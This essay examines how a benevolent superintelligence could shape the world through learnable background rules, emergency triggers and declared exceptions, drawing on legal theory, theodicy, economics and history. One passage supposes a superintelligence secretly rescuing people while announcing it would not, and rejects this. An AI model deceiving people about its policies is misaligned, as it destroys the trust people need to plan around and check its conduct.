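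Another count, in *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code* (2010), put American federal statutes at over 22 million words, so the two counts probably don't cover quite the same text. On either count, American law is about three times too long. German legislation was well within the limit in 1994 and about a day over it in 2018. But even in 1994, hardly any Germans can have known all of it. People also have to obey regulations, which are separate from legislation. According to *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), regulations appear to have driven the growth of American federal law since 1998.

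Learning the law would take much longer than reading it. Suppose each rule is 50 words long and a diligent person can permanently learn ten rules a day. A law of 7.2 million words would contain 144,000 rules, which would take her 39 years to learn. In a month she could learn 300 rules, or 15,000 words, about twice the length of the US Constitution with its amendments. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked for background rules that people could "learn and understand" in a reasonable time, which is a far stricter standard than being able to read them.

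Another reader liked what he thought was an Icelandic custom of reciting the whole law aloud before each legislative session. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker recited a third of the law each summer, originally from memory. This must have kept the law fairly short, since at least one person had to know it by heart.

An exchange in the same discussion illustrates why short laws are hard to write. One reader claimed that the best tax code would fill about a page, with a list of income brackets, their rates and a few deductions. Someone replied that he hoped each rate applied only to the income within its bracket. Otherwise, a worker whose income rose by a dollar to $40,000 would owe another $2,000 in tax. A third reader asked how the code would define income and whether it would tax corporations. He expected any tax system that people would want to live under to need far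 more than several dozen pages, and pointed out that courts and regulators have to settle whatever the statute leaves out.

Background rules avoid part of this problem. Legislators have to define income because taxpayers and officials apply the law from its wording and may disagree. But once the superintelligence has changed human bodies, people don't need to define a bone for their bones to heal. People also learn how the world behaves mostly by living in it. A child can catch a ball without knowing any equations and speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. People could therefore learn some background rules that would take many pages to write down.

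Rules that are easy to learn separately can be hard to use together. Ten rules can interact in 45 pairs, and 100 rules in 4,950. A beginner can learn the rules of the board game Go in a few minutes, yet people study its strategy all their lives. Similar difficulty would be a problem for parents trying to work out from a superintelligence's rules whether a cliff path was safe for their children.

### Rules and standards

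Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a requirement to drive reasonably. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains the choice between them mainly by when someone works out what the law requires. Legislators do this in advance if they write a rule, but leave it to a judge afterwards if they set a standard, so drivers have to guess in the meantime. Rules therefore usually take more work to create, but are easier for people to follow and for judges to apply.

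Suppose it costs $1 million to work out a precise rule and $100,000 to write a vague standard. Each decision then costs people and courts $1 under the rule and $10 under the standard. The rule is cheaper overall if people make more than 100,000 decisions, so precise rules make sense for common activities like driving. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter. A rule can run to hundreds of pages, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at one or two facts.

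Montana once required drivers only to keep to a reasonable speed, and a court struck down the law because it was too vague for drivers to know how fast they could go. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that standards like this will become more attractive as computers get better at predicting how courts will apply them. If a car could reliably show its driver what speed a judge would consider reasonable, she wouldn't need a posted limit.

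AI developers face a similar choice about how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, though it accepts that judgement makes a model less predictable. Anthropic thinks clear rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. OpenAI's Model Spec combines fixed limits with default behaviour that users can change. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 would require a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Because these documents govern how a model acts rather than how the world works, a superintelligence that relied on judgement, as Anthropic prefers, might well decide that people were better off with fixed background rules.

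A superintelligence could easily work out what should happen in every situation, so on Kaplow's account it would have little reason to leave its rules vague. But people would still have to find out what it had decided, and nobody could learn a separate rule for every situation. The superintelligence could instead tell each person only the rules that applied to her, when she needed them.

### A rule for each person

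Some legal scholars expect human governments to do something like this. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett imagine legislators who set only a general goal. A machine turns that goal into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, for all possible situations, and sends each citizen the one she needs. The commands would be clear, like a rule, and would also fit each citizen's circumstances, like a standard.

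Casey and Niblett's *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* gives an early example, the smart traffic light. Its full instructions, which depend on the weather, the time of day and the positions of other cars, would be incomprehensible to a driver, but she only has to know whether the light is red or green. Yudkowsky described the same arrangement in his reply, in which a complicated process produces a simple result. Understanding a command is less useful than understanding a rule, though, because a driver who can obey the light still can't work out before leaving home whether it will be green when she arrives.

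Casey and Niblett warn that legislators would have to state their goals exactly. A program that set speed limits only to minimise accidents would set them at zero. A competent superintelligence would presumably avoid this mistake, but human legislators often haven't agreed on what a law is for.

Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021), in *Personalized Law*, propose letting the law vary from person to person. Ben-Shahar (2022), in *What Is Personalized Law?*, suggests making dangerous drivers go more slowly, giving people who are prone to mistakes longer to withdraw from contracts, and basing the age for buying alcohol on the risk a particular person creates. He argues that treating people uniformly is unjust when they differ in relevant ways. He also told the University of Chicago Law School (2022) that educated and affluent people benefit disproportionately from uniform protections. General background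 rules could have the same drawback, since the climbers who understood them best would gain most.

Instead of giving each climber commands, a superintelligence could forecast how it would respond to her choices. It might tell her that it will catch her if she takes the north ridge and slips, but not if she leaves her rope at home. She couldn't prove the forecast wrong by choosing differently, because it covers whatever she chooses. She could plan that day's climb without learning any general rules, which Fuller and Hayek wanted in order to let people plan.

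### What personal forecasts would leave out

Forecasts work less well for a whole career than for a single climb. Twenty yes-or-no decisions can combine in more than a million ways, and nobody can listen to a million forecasts. The superintelligence could summarise them, perhaps by telling the climber that it will always catch her if she carries a rope. But if she can rely on that in every situation, it is a rule, though it applies only to her. People who want to plan far ahead therefore need rules of some kind, but forecasts might make it unnecessary for everyone to have the same ones.

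Shared rules help people act together. Ben-Shahar raises the worry that personalised law could disturb coordination, and his book with Porat has a chapter on the problem. A driver at a junction can judge when to pull out partly because she knows how fast the other cars should be going. In the mountain town, three climbers on a rope would need to know one another's forecasts, and the guide who trained them would need to know all three. The superintelligence could tell them, but the forecasts might reveal things the climbers would rather keep private. Climbers would also find it harder to learn from their predecessors, because the same fall could end differently for each person, so a guidebook would be of little use to other climbers.

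People could also check shared rules more easily than case-by-case help. If broken bones normally healed within a day and then took longer, thousands of patients would soon notice. If the superintelligence changed how it treated one woman, she would have only her own experience as evidence. Ben-Shahar mentions the fear that governments could use opaque personal commands to advance perverse policies. A benevolent superintelligence would not do this, but people would find it harder to confirm that it was benevolent if it treated each person differently.

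In *Tailoring ex Machina*, Klass makes a different objection to personalised law. Lawmakers can't settle their goals first and leave the rest to computer scientists and statisticians, he argues, because people revise their goals, and sometimes abandon them, as they work out how to achieve them. A superintelligence could update its forecasts whenever a climber changed her mind. But if she always knew in advance how each route would turn out, she would have less reason to try one and perhaps discover that she preferred skiing. Like Swinburne's questioner, who reads the effects of his actions on a screen, she would get answers only to the questions she thought to ask, unless the superintelligence chose to tell her more.

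Personal treatment can also discourage people from improving themselves. If skilled doctors must meet a higher legal standard, as Ben-Shahar and Porat propose, some doctors may choose not to become as skilled. Similarly, a climber might stay unskilled to keep the superintelligence's protection. Ben-Shahar and Porat also discuss people who fake traits to get better treatment, though such people couldn't fool a superintelligence.

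In *Why Personalized Law?*, Eidenmueller (2021) thinks personalised law rests on welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters in judging a law or policy. He considers welfarism highly problematic. If he is right, personalised law should appeal least to people who value agency for its own sake, and they have the strongest reasons to want fixed rules.

None of these losses seems large enough to make personal forecasts a bad way to help someone with a single dangerous decision. A climber who asks whether a slope will avalanche this afternoon needs a true answer, and giving one doesn't stop anyone from following general rules the rest of the time. The losses are more serious if forecasts replace the rules altogether.

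### Loopholes

People can study any fixed rule for ways to harm others. Casey and Niblett point out that taxpayers who know the exact content of a tax law can arrange their affairs to defeat its purpose. If 1,000 people each independently have a 1 per cent chance of finding a way round a rule, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed. Because the rule is the same for everyone, others can then copy the method for as long as the rule lasts.

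A superintelligence could look for loopholes before it introduced a rule, and would find far more of them than a legislature could. For example, it would notice that if bones heal in a day, a violent husband could break his wife's arm on Friday and leave no fracture for a doctor to find on Monday. It could make healed bones show a line on an X-ray for ten years. This would help expose the husband, but people would have one more thing to learn. If the superintelligence dealt with every loophole this way, its rules might become as complicated as a tax code.

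Casey and Niblett describe another remedy, in which a government commits itself to the exact content of a law but reveals it only after people have acted. Taxpayers can't search for technicalities in a law they haven't seen, so they have to follow its spirit. They call this a partial solution, and recommend it where evasion is a greater concern than uncertainty. It would be a poor way for a superintelligence to govern, because people couldn't plan around its rules. A climber, for example, wouldn't know whether it would heal a broken leg when she decided what risks to take.

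The superintelligence could also add a broad standard against using the rules to harm others. But a shopkeeper harms a rival by attracting the rival's customers, so the superintelligence would have to judge which harms to prevent. It would then be policing individual acts, much like Yudkowsky's early Sysop.

Loopholes in a superintelligence's background rules may do less damage than loopholes in tax law. If an accountant finds a gap in a tax law, his client may be able to keep the money legally. But a murderer who discovers that a rule against bullets doesn't stop poison can still be arrested, because human laws would continue to apply unless the superintelligence abolished them. His victim would also be no worse off than without the rule.

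The worst loopholes are those in which the rule itself helps the attacker, as fast healing helps the violent husband. If nobody could starve, a kidnapper could keep a prisoner for years without bringing food. A superintelligence could keep its rules short by concentrating on closing these loopholes and leaving the others to the police.

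## How fixed rules could handle emergencies

Police officers can handle crimes that nobody foresaw because they decide what to do when they arrive. A superintelligence that only maintained background rules could not do this. If its rules didn't cover some danger, it would have to either let people suffer or intervene outside its rules. Anyone who favours fixed rules has to say which it should do.

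Emergencies differ in how many people they threaten and in whether anybody expected them. In the mountain town, everyone knows that climbers fall, though not who will be next. Everyone also knows that the lake above the town will flood the whole valley if the ice wall holding it back gives way. But nobody expects a local chemist's new painkiller to slowly turn muscle into bone in people whose bones heal in a day. A superintelligence would foresee more of these surprises than a government could, but it can't have a rule ready for everything people might invent.

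### Four designs

The superintelligence could build safety into the way the world works. For example, it could prevent anyone from falling faster than eight metres a second, the speed a person reaches after dropping a little over three metres. Climbers would still break their legs, but they would seldom die. Applying this rule would take no judgement, but it would also slow down ski racers, who drop 14 metres every second when they ski at 100 kilometres an hour down a 30-degree slope. The superintelligence could exempt skiers, but it would then have to decide what counts as skiing.

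A public emergency trigger is an announced condition, the same for everyone, under which the superintelligence steps in. Such a trigger would leave the skiers alone. For example, the superintelligence might announce that it will catch anybody whose fall would otherwise be fatal. It would have to predict which falls would kill, but that is a question of fact, and climbers can usually guess the answer. It would not consider a climber's character or prospects, as it would if it caught only those who would benefit overall.

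A set procedure for amending the rules is too slow to save a climber who is already falling. It could deal with the lake if the ice gave years of warning, and with the painkiller after the first deaths. The superintelligence could also make a rare exception to its own rules and immediately tell everyone what it had done and why. For example, it could destroy the painkiller on the day the chemist first made it.

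| | Falling climber | Flood from the lake | New painkiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in safety | Prevents most deaths, but slows skiers | Works if a rule keeps the ice in place | No help |
| Public trigger | Prevents the deaths | Works if the trigger covers floods | Works only if the trigger is very broad |
| Amendment | Too slow | Works with enough warning | Too slow for the first victims |
| Declared exception | Works, but would soon be routine | Works | Works |

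Exceptions can handle any emergency, but climbers fall so often that catching them this way would amount to case-by-case help. It would be better to use a trigger for common dangers and save exceptions for unexpected ones.

A rule with a broad enough trigger might make exceptions unnecessary. The superintelligence could promise to step in whenever a single cause was about to kill more than 100 people within a month. People could learn the rule in a minute, and it would cover the lake and probably the painkiller without mentioning either. But smoking kills more than 100 people a month in any large country, so the superintelligence would have to stop people from smoking. If it exempted risks that people choose for themselves, it would have to decide whether patients who took the painkiller had chosen that risk.

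### Stopping only the worst harms

In *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), the philosopher James Sterba describes a policy of preventing only the worst harms. He accepts that a good God might leave people free to imagine crimes, plan them and take the first steps, and might ignore wrongs that do no significant harm. But he argues that God would step in at the last stage of a terrible crime, for example just before a torturer began. Since this evidently doesn't happen, Sterba concludes that there is no such God.

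Another philosopher, William Hasker, objects that a God who did this would be running "a sort of moral kindergarten", in which people would have no serious reason to look after one another. Sterba (2021), in *Sixteen Contributors*, replies with a story about a kidnapping. You are standing close to a small boy when some men try to force him into a car. If you try to save him and can't quite manage it, God completes the rescue. If you do nothing because you expect God to act, the men drive off. Many miles later, police stop them for a broken tail light and free the boy, who is alive but terrified.

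After a few such cases you would notice that the worst never happens, but that victims still suffer serious harm whenever people who could have helped them stand by. Sterba thinks this would leave plenty of opportunity to become a better person, because you would be responsible for the harm that God left for you to prevent.

People could learn this pattern and rely on it as they would on a background rule. But the superintelligence would have to judge whether each bystander had done enough. It could avoid this by always acting at the same late moment. If it caught every falling climber just above the ground, regardless of who else was there, a companion who grabbed the rope in time would still spare the climber a horrible fall.

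The boy's terror is harder to accept, because he suffers it so that a bystander can have a meaningful choice. Sterba holds that God should not permit serious harm merely to provide people with goods they would morally prefer not to have, such as the opportunity to console a rape victim. A decent bystander would surely give up his meaningful choice to spare the boy. Sterba says he would want God to prevent the terror too, and claims only that a world with the limited policy would be much better than ours.

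Cheryl Chen, another of Sterba's critics, suggests that more people might choose to do wrong if God always blocked the results, a problem that a superintelligence would also face. Sterba answers that Hitler might then have had even more followers, but they would always have failed, and only Nazis would prefer what actually happened. Besides, if everyone knew that the superintelligence stopped all murders, people would have little reason to attempt one.

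Bruce Reichenbach argues that people judge suffering by comparison, so if God prevented every horror, lesser harms would become the new horrors and God would have to prevent those too. Sterba doubts that anyone would regard the common cold this way, even if it were the worst illness left, and he is probably right. But once falls no longer killed anyone in the mountain town, people might find it intolerable that falls still paralysed some climbers and campaign, perhaps rightly, to extend the trigger.

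### Arbitrary lines

Peter van Inwagen thinks there may be no correct place to stop preventing horrors. In the story he tells to defend belief in God, God has to leave many horrors in the world so that people understand what it means to be separated from him. But God could have prevented any one of them and people would still have understood.

Van Inwagen (2005) uses the example of a prisoner called Blodgett to show that God could still be blameless. Blodgett is serving ten years for assault and asks to leave a day early. The last day harms him and deters nobody, so if officials must prevent every harm that serves no purpose, they have to let him go. But he could have made the same request before he entered prison, and then asked for another day off, and another, until he served no time. Van Inwagen concludes that it can be right to draw an arbitrary line. He compares horrors to the raindrops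 that fell on England in the nineteenth century. England needed rain to be fertile, but there was no minimum number of drops that would have kept it fertile.

The example is less convincing if small effects add up. If ten-year sentences prevent 1,000 more assaults than no punishment would, each day of the sentence prevents about a quarter of an assault on average, which is too little to notice. Similarly, each rescue might make climbers slightly more careless. A legislature could never measure such effects, but a superintelligence might, and it could look for the line that does the most good. Small changes near that line would make little difference, so it could choose a round number that people would remember.

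A superintelligence also doesn't have to allow any horrors. It can catch every climber who would otherwise die, and the boundary between living and dying is not arbitrary. It faces van Inwagen's problem of having to draw an arbitrary line only with lesser harms. If it prevents paralysis, it has to decide whether to prevent the loss of a hand, and then of a finger.

Someone who loses a finger just outside the line could complain that saving it would have done no harm. Van Inwagen admits that his answer would be "cold comfort" to a victim. But if the line is public, the superintelligence can give a better answer than van Inwagen's God can. People rely on a line once they know where it is, and if the superintelligence helped one person beyond it, everyone else would have to wonder whether it would help them too. Most people accept that a citizen can't vote the day before her eighteenth birthday,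 even though one more day will make almost no difference to her judgment.

A published rule can still draw the line in the wrong place. In an earlier paper, *The Magnitude, Duration, and Distribution of Evil*, van Inwagen (1988) observed that a $25 parking fine isn't unjust merely because $24.99 would deter people equally well. But he conceded that a $5,000 fine would be wrong if $25 was enough, so he still had to explain why God permits so much evil. Similarly, a superintelligence could reasonably refuse to argue about whether its trigger should cover one finger or two. But it would need a much better reason for leaving climbers paralysed, and publishing the rule wouldn't provide one.

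### Preventing and steering

For dangers that no trigger covers, Yudkowsky's 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" suggests that a superintelligence acting on people's considered wishes should need less agreement among them to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky soon decided to treat this principle as optional.

The principle makes sense because preventing one outcome leaves most others open. If the town has eight equally likely futures, ruling out one takes about 0.2 bits of influence, while choosing one takes three bits. Destroying the new painkiller would leave people free to look for a safer drug or vote for slower healing, whereas redesigning everyone's muscles to tolerate it would make that decision for them. An exception should therefore stop the immediate danger and leave the remedy to the usual procedure for changing the rules. But this works only if exceptions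 are rare, because a superintelligence that ruled out seven of the eight futures would have chosen the eighth.

Yudkowsky guessed that the more obviously people needed "emergency first aid", the more likely their considered wishes were to agree, so an AI could act without a detailed picture of what each person wanted. He also wanted the AI to "shut up and help" without arguing or showing its reasoning, which he thought would hurt people because they should work out their own philosophy.

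This advice conflicts with declaring exceptions openly, since people can't plan around an exception they don't understand. But the superintelligence wouldn't need to explain its philosophy. It could say that it destroyed a drug because the drug would have killed thousands, and that it would do the same again.

### Night-watchmen

Some writers would give a superintelligence few duties beyond preventing disasters. They take the idea from Robert Nozick, who argued for a "night-watchman state" that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. An AI safety researcher applies this idea to world politics in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). The United States and China might agree to build such an ASI together so that neither has to race for an AI that could dominate the other.

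This night-watchman would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, and prevent anyone from building a rival that could overpower it. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night-watchman would tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the night-watchman would destroy the invading army's weapons without hurting anyone. National governments would still handle ordinary murders. A panel of people or AIs could settle unclear cases, and the major powers could change the night-watchman's duties or retire it by consensus.

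Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to space. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligence to enforce a short universal code. It would stop settlers from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe. Punishing them afterwards would be useless, because news of a crime could take millions of years to reach the next galaxy. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

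Forethought also addresses dangers that nobody foresaw. If someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, all the nightwatchmen would receive the information and start guarding against it. But an update procedure also carries risks. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could prevent moral and social progress, while dangerous people could evade a code that is too narrow or rewrite one that is too easy to change. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce nothing else.

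Either proposal would leave people very free but do little for the mountain town. In a normal year nobody invades the town or releases a virus there, so a night-watchman would prevent none of its deaths. It would let climbers fall, and it might not even stop the lake from flooding, since a flood is not a breach of the peace.

Even a short list of duties tends to grow. The night-watchman for world politics would also stop countries from claiming distant galaxies too early and from using "underhanded negotiation tactics". One example is the United States threatening to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed an agreement. To stop such tactics, the night-watchman would have to decide which threats are unfair, and diplomats would have good reason to plead with it. A rule that triggers a rescue when a climber falls would save more people in an ordinary year and require much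 less judgement.

### Building below the lake

The usual objection to guaranteed rescue is that people will rely on it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in 1977. A government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and people wouldn't if they were sure that it would never protect them. But they know that it will build dams and levees once the houses exist, so they build there anyway.

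Suppose 200 families in the mountain town would each gain $20,000 by building on flat land below the lake. A dam costs $10 million, and without one a flood will do $30 million of damage to the houses. Once the houses are there, the town council will build the dam, because it costs less than the flood damage. The families can foresee this, so they build. The town spends $10 million, and the families gain only $4 million in total. If the council could commit to never building a dam, each family would expect to gain $20,000 from building there but lose $150,000 in the flood, so they would build elsewhere. A ban on building below the lake would have the same result.

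The economist James Buchanan described a similar problem in 1975, which he called the Samaritan's dilemma. A Samaritan decides whether to help another person, and that person decides whether to work. The table ranks each person's results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the Samaritan's result first.

| | Recipient works | Recipient doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

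The Samaritan does better by helping, whatever the recipient does. The recipient knows this, so he stops working and gets his best result, while she gets only her second best. She could make him work by threatening to refuse help if he didn't, because he prefers working with help (a payoff of 3) to not working and getting none (1). But if he still didn't work, carrying out the threat would leave her with 1 instead of the 3 she could have had by helping. Buchanan thought that modern people had become too soft to carry out such threats.

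Both examples change when rescue is perfect and free, because reliance no longer creates the waste that economists usually dislike about it. If the superintelligence can hold back the lake at no cost, the families gain $4 million, nobody pays for a dam, and the flood plain becomes a sensible place to live. The Samaritan also loses no money, so if she cares only about the recipient's welfare, and he is right about what is good for him, she should be as happy as he is when he stops working.

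People might still lose other things, including the habit of taking care. If the superintelligence prevents only deaths, careless climbers will break more bones. Suppose a trigger saves ten lives a year but doubles the number of broken bones from 100 to 200. If each takes 60 days to heal, climbers lose another 6,000 days, or about 16 years. The ten people saved may have 400 years of life ahead of them between them, so the trigger is still well worth having. If bones heal in a day, climbers lose only another 100 days.

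Climbers might also lose skill, which would matter most if the superintelligence left. The families below the lake would then have a bigger problem than the climbers, because their houses would still be below the lake when the protection ended. The superintelligence could reduce the danger by announcing well in advance when it would stop holding back the water.

Some people would also miss the danger. In 2017, Alex Honnold climbed El Capitan, a cliff about 900 metres high in California, without a rope. If everyone had known that a superintelligence would catch him, the climb would still have been a remarkable athletic feat, but he wouldn't have been risking his life. The superintelligence could let climbers like him decline its protection in advance, but one of them may change his mind as he falls. If he can get the protection back by shouting, he was never in much danger, but if he can't,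 the superintelligence has to watch him die while he begs for help.

Few people want to risk death for its own sake, so their wish is a poor reason to withhold rescue from everyone else, especially from people who haven't chosen the risk. Van Inwagen tells a story about Earthquake Country, where nobody lived until prospectors found gold. Many people who were not in need moved there to get rich, and earthquakes killed or maimed many of them. He uses the story to argue that people's choices can be responsible for deaths in natural disasters, but he mentions that many of the prospectors brought their families. Refusing to rescue the prospectors might teach other adults to be careful, but the prospectors' children had no choice about moving there.

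### Promising not to help

A superintelligence might try to keep people careful by announcing that it wouldn't rescue them and then rescuing them anyway. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky remarks that this trick "didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke", who successively ran the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve never promised to protect investors from their mistakes, but it cut interest rates after the stock market crash of 1987 and again during the financial crisis of 1998. Many investors concluded that it would always help when markets fell far enough. In March 2008, it helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. When Lehman Brothers got into trouble that September, many people expected another rescue, and its bankruptcy caused a panic.

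Climbers would notice if falls stopped killing people, just as investors paid attention to what the Federal Reserve did. The superintelligence could hide its help better by letting some climbers die, but it would then be sacrificing them to keep up the deception.

Lying would also spoil every other design. People can plan around a trigger only if they believe the announcement, and an openly declared exception reassures them only if they trust the explanation. If people discovered that the superintelligence had lied about rescuing climbers, they would have reason to doubt its promises about the lake. It would do better to announce a rescue policy it could bear to carry out, even if that made some people careless.

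### Exceptions that ended and exceptions that spread

Governments have long suspended rules in emergencies. An Act of 1844 allowed the Bank of England to issue £14 million of banknotes without gold to back them, and required gold for every further note. This stopped the Bank from printing money freely, but it also limited how much the Bank could lend in a panic. In the crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government publicly told the Bank that it could exceed the limit. Each time the panic eased, and the limit came back into force. The Bank exceeded the limit only in 1857.

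Suspensions of the limit stayed rare partly because borrowers had to pay for them. The government made the Bank charge at least 8 per cent interest in 1847, and 10 per cent in the later crises, so that nobody would use the extra money for longer than they had to. Bankers could still guess that the government would suspend the limit again, so they could rely on rescue to some extent, but only at a high interest rate.

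Germany's constitution of 1919 contained a much looser exception. Article 48 let the president take whatever measures he thought necessary if public order was seriously in danger, though parliament could cancel them. In the early 1920s, President Friedrich Ebert used the article against uprisings, and later for economic policy. In July 1930, parliament cancelled an emergency decree on the budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued the decree again. In 1931, he signed 44 emergency decrees while parliament passed only 34 laws. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, he used Article 48 to suspend basic rights, and they remained suspended until the Nazis fell.

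The British exception suspended a single numerical limit, and everyone could see when the Bank was back within it. Under the German exception, almost any political trouble could count as a danger to public order, and the president could dismiss the parliament that was supposed to restrain him. Hindenburg's advisers also wanted to govern without parliament, an ambition that a benevolent superintelligence would not have.

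The superintelligence's exceptions could still spread, because each one would do some good. If it broke its rules for the worst disaster of the decade, it would notice that the second worst was nearly as bad. Blodgett's argument would then work in reverse, and the superintelligence would add one exception at a time until it was helping everyone case by case. It could limit itself to three exceptions a century, but it might then have to let a fourth disaster happen, and people would have reason to hide smaller dangers from it so that it still had exceptions left for larger ones.

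A better safeguard would be to give every exception an end date and turn it into a rule for similar cases. After destroying the painkiller, the superintelligence could announce that for the next five years it would block any drug that turned muscle into bone, unless people voted to make the rule permanent. It should make an exception only if it is willing to do the same in every similar case. People would have more rules to learn, but the number would grow slowly. If the superintelligence made one exception every ten years and people kept them all, there would be 100 new triggers after 1,000 years, which someone learning ten a day could learn in ten days.
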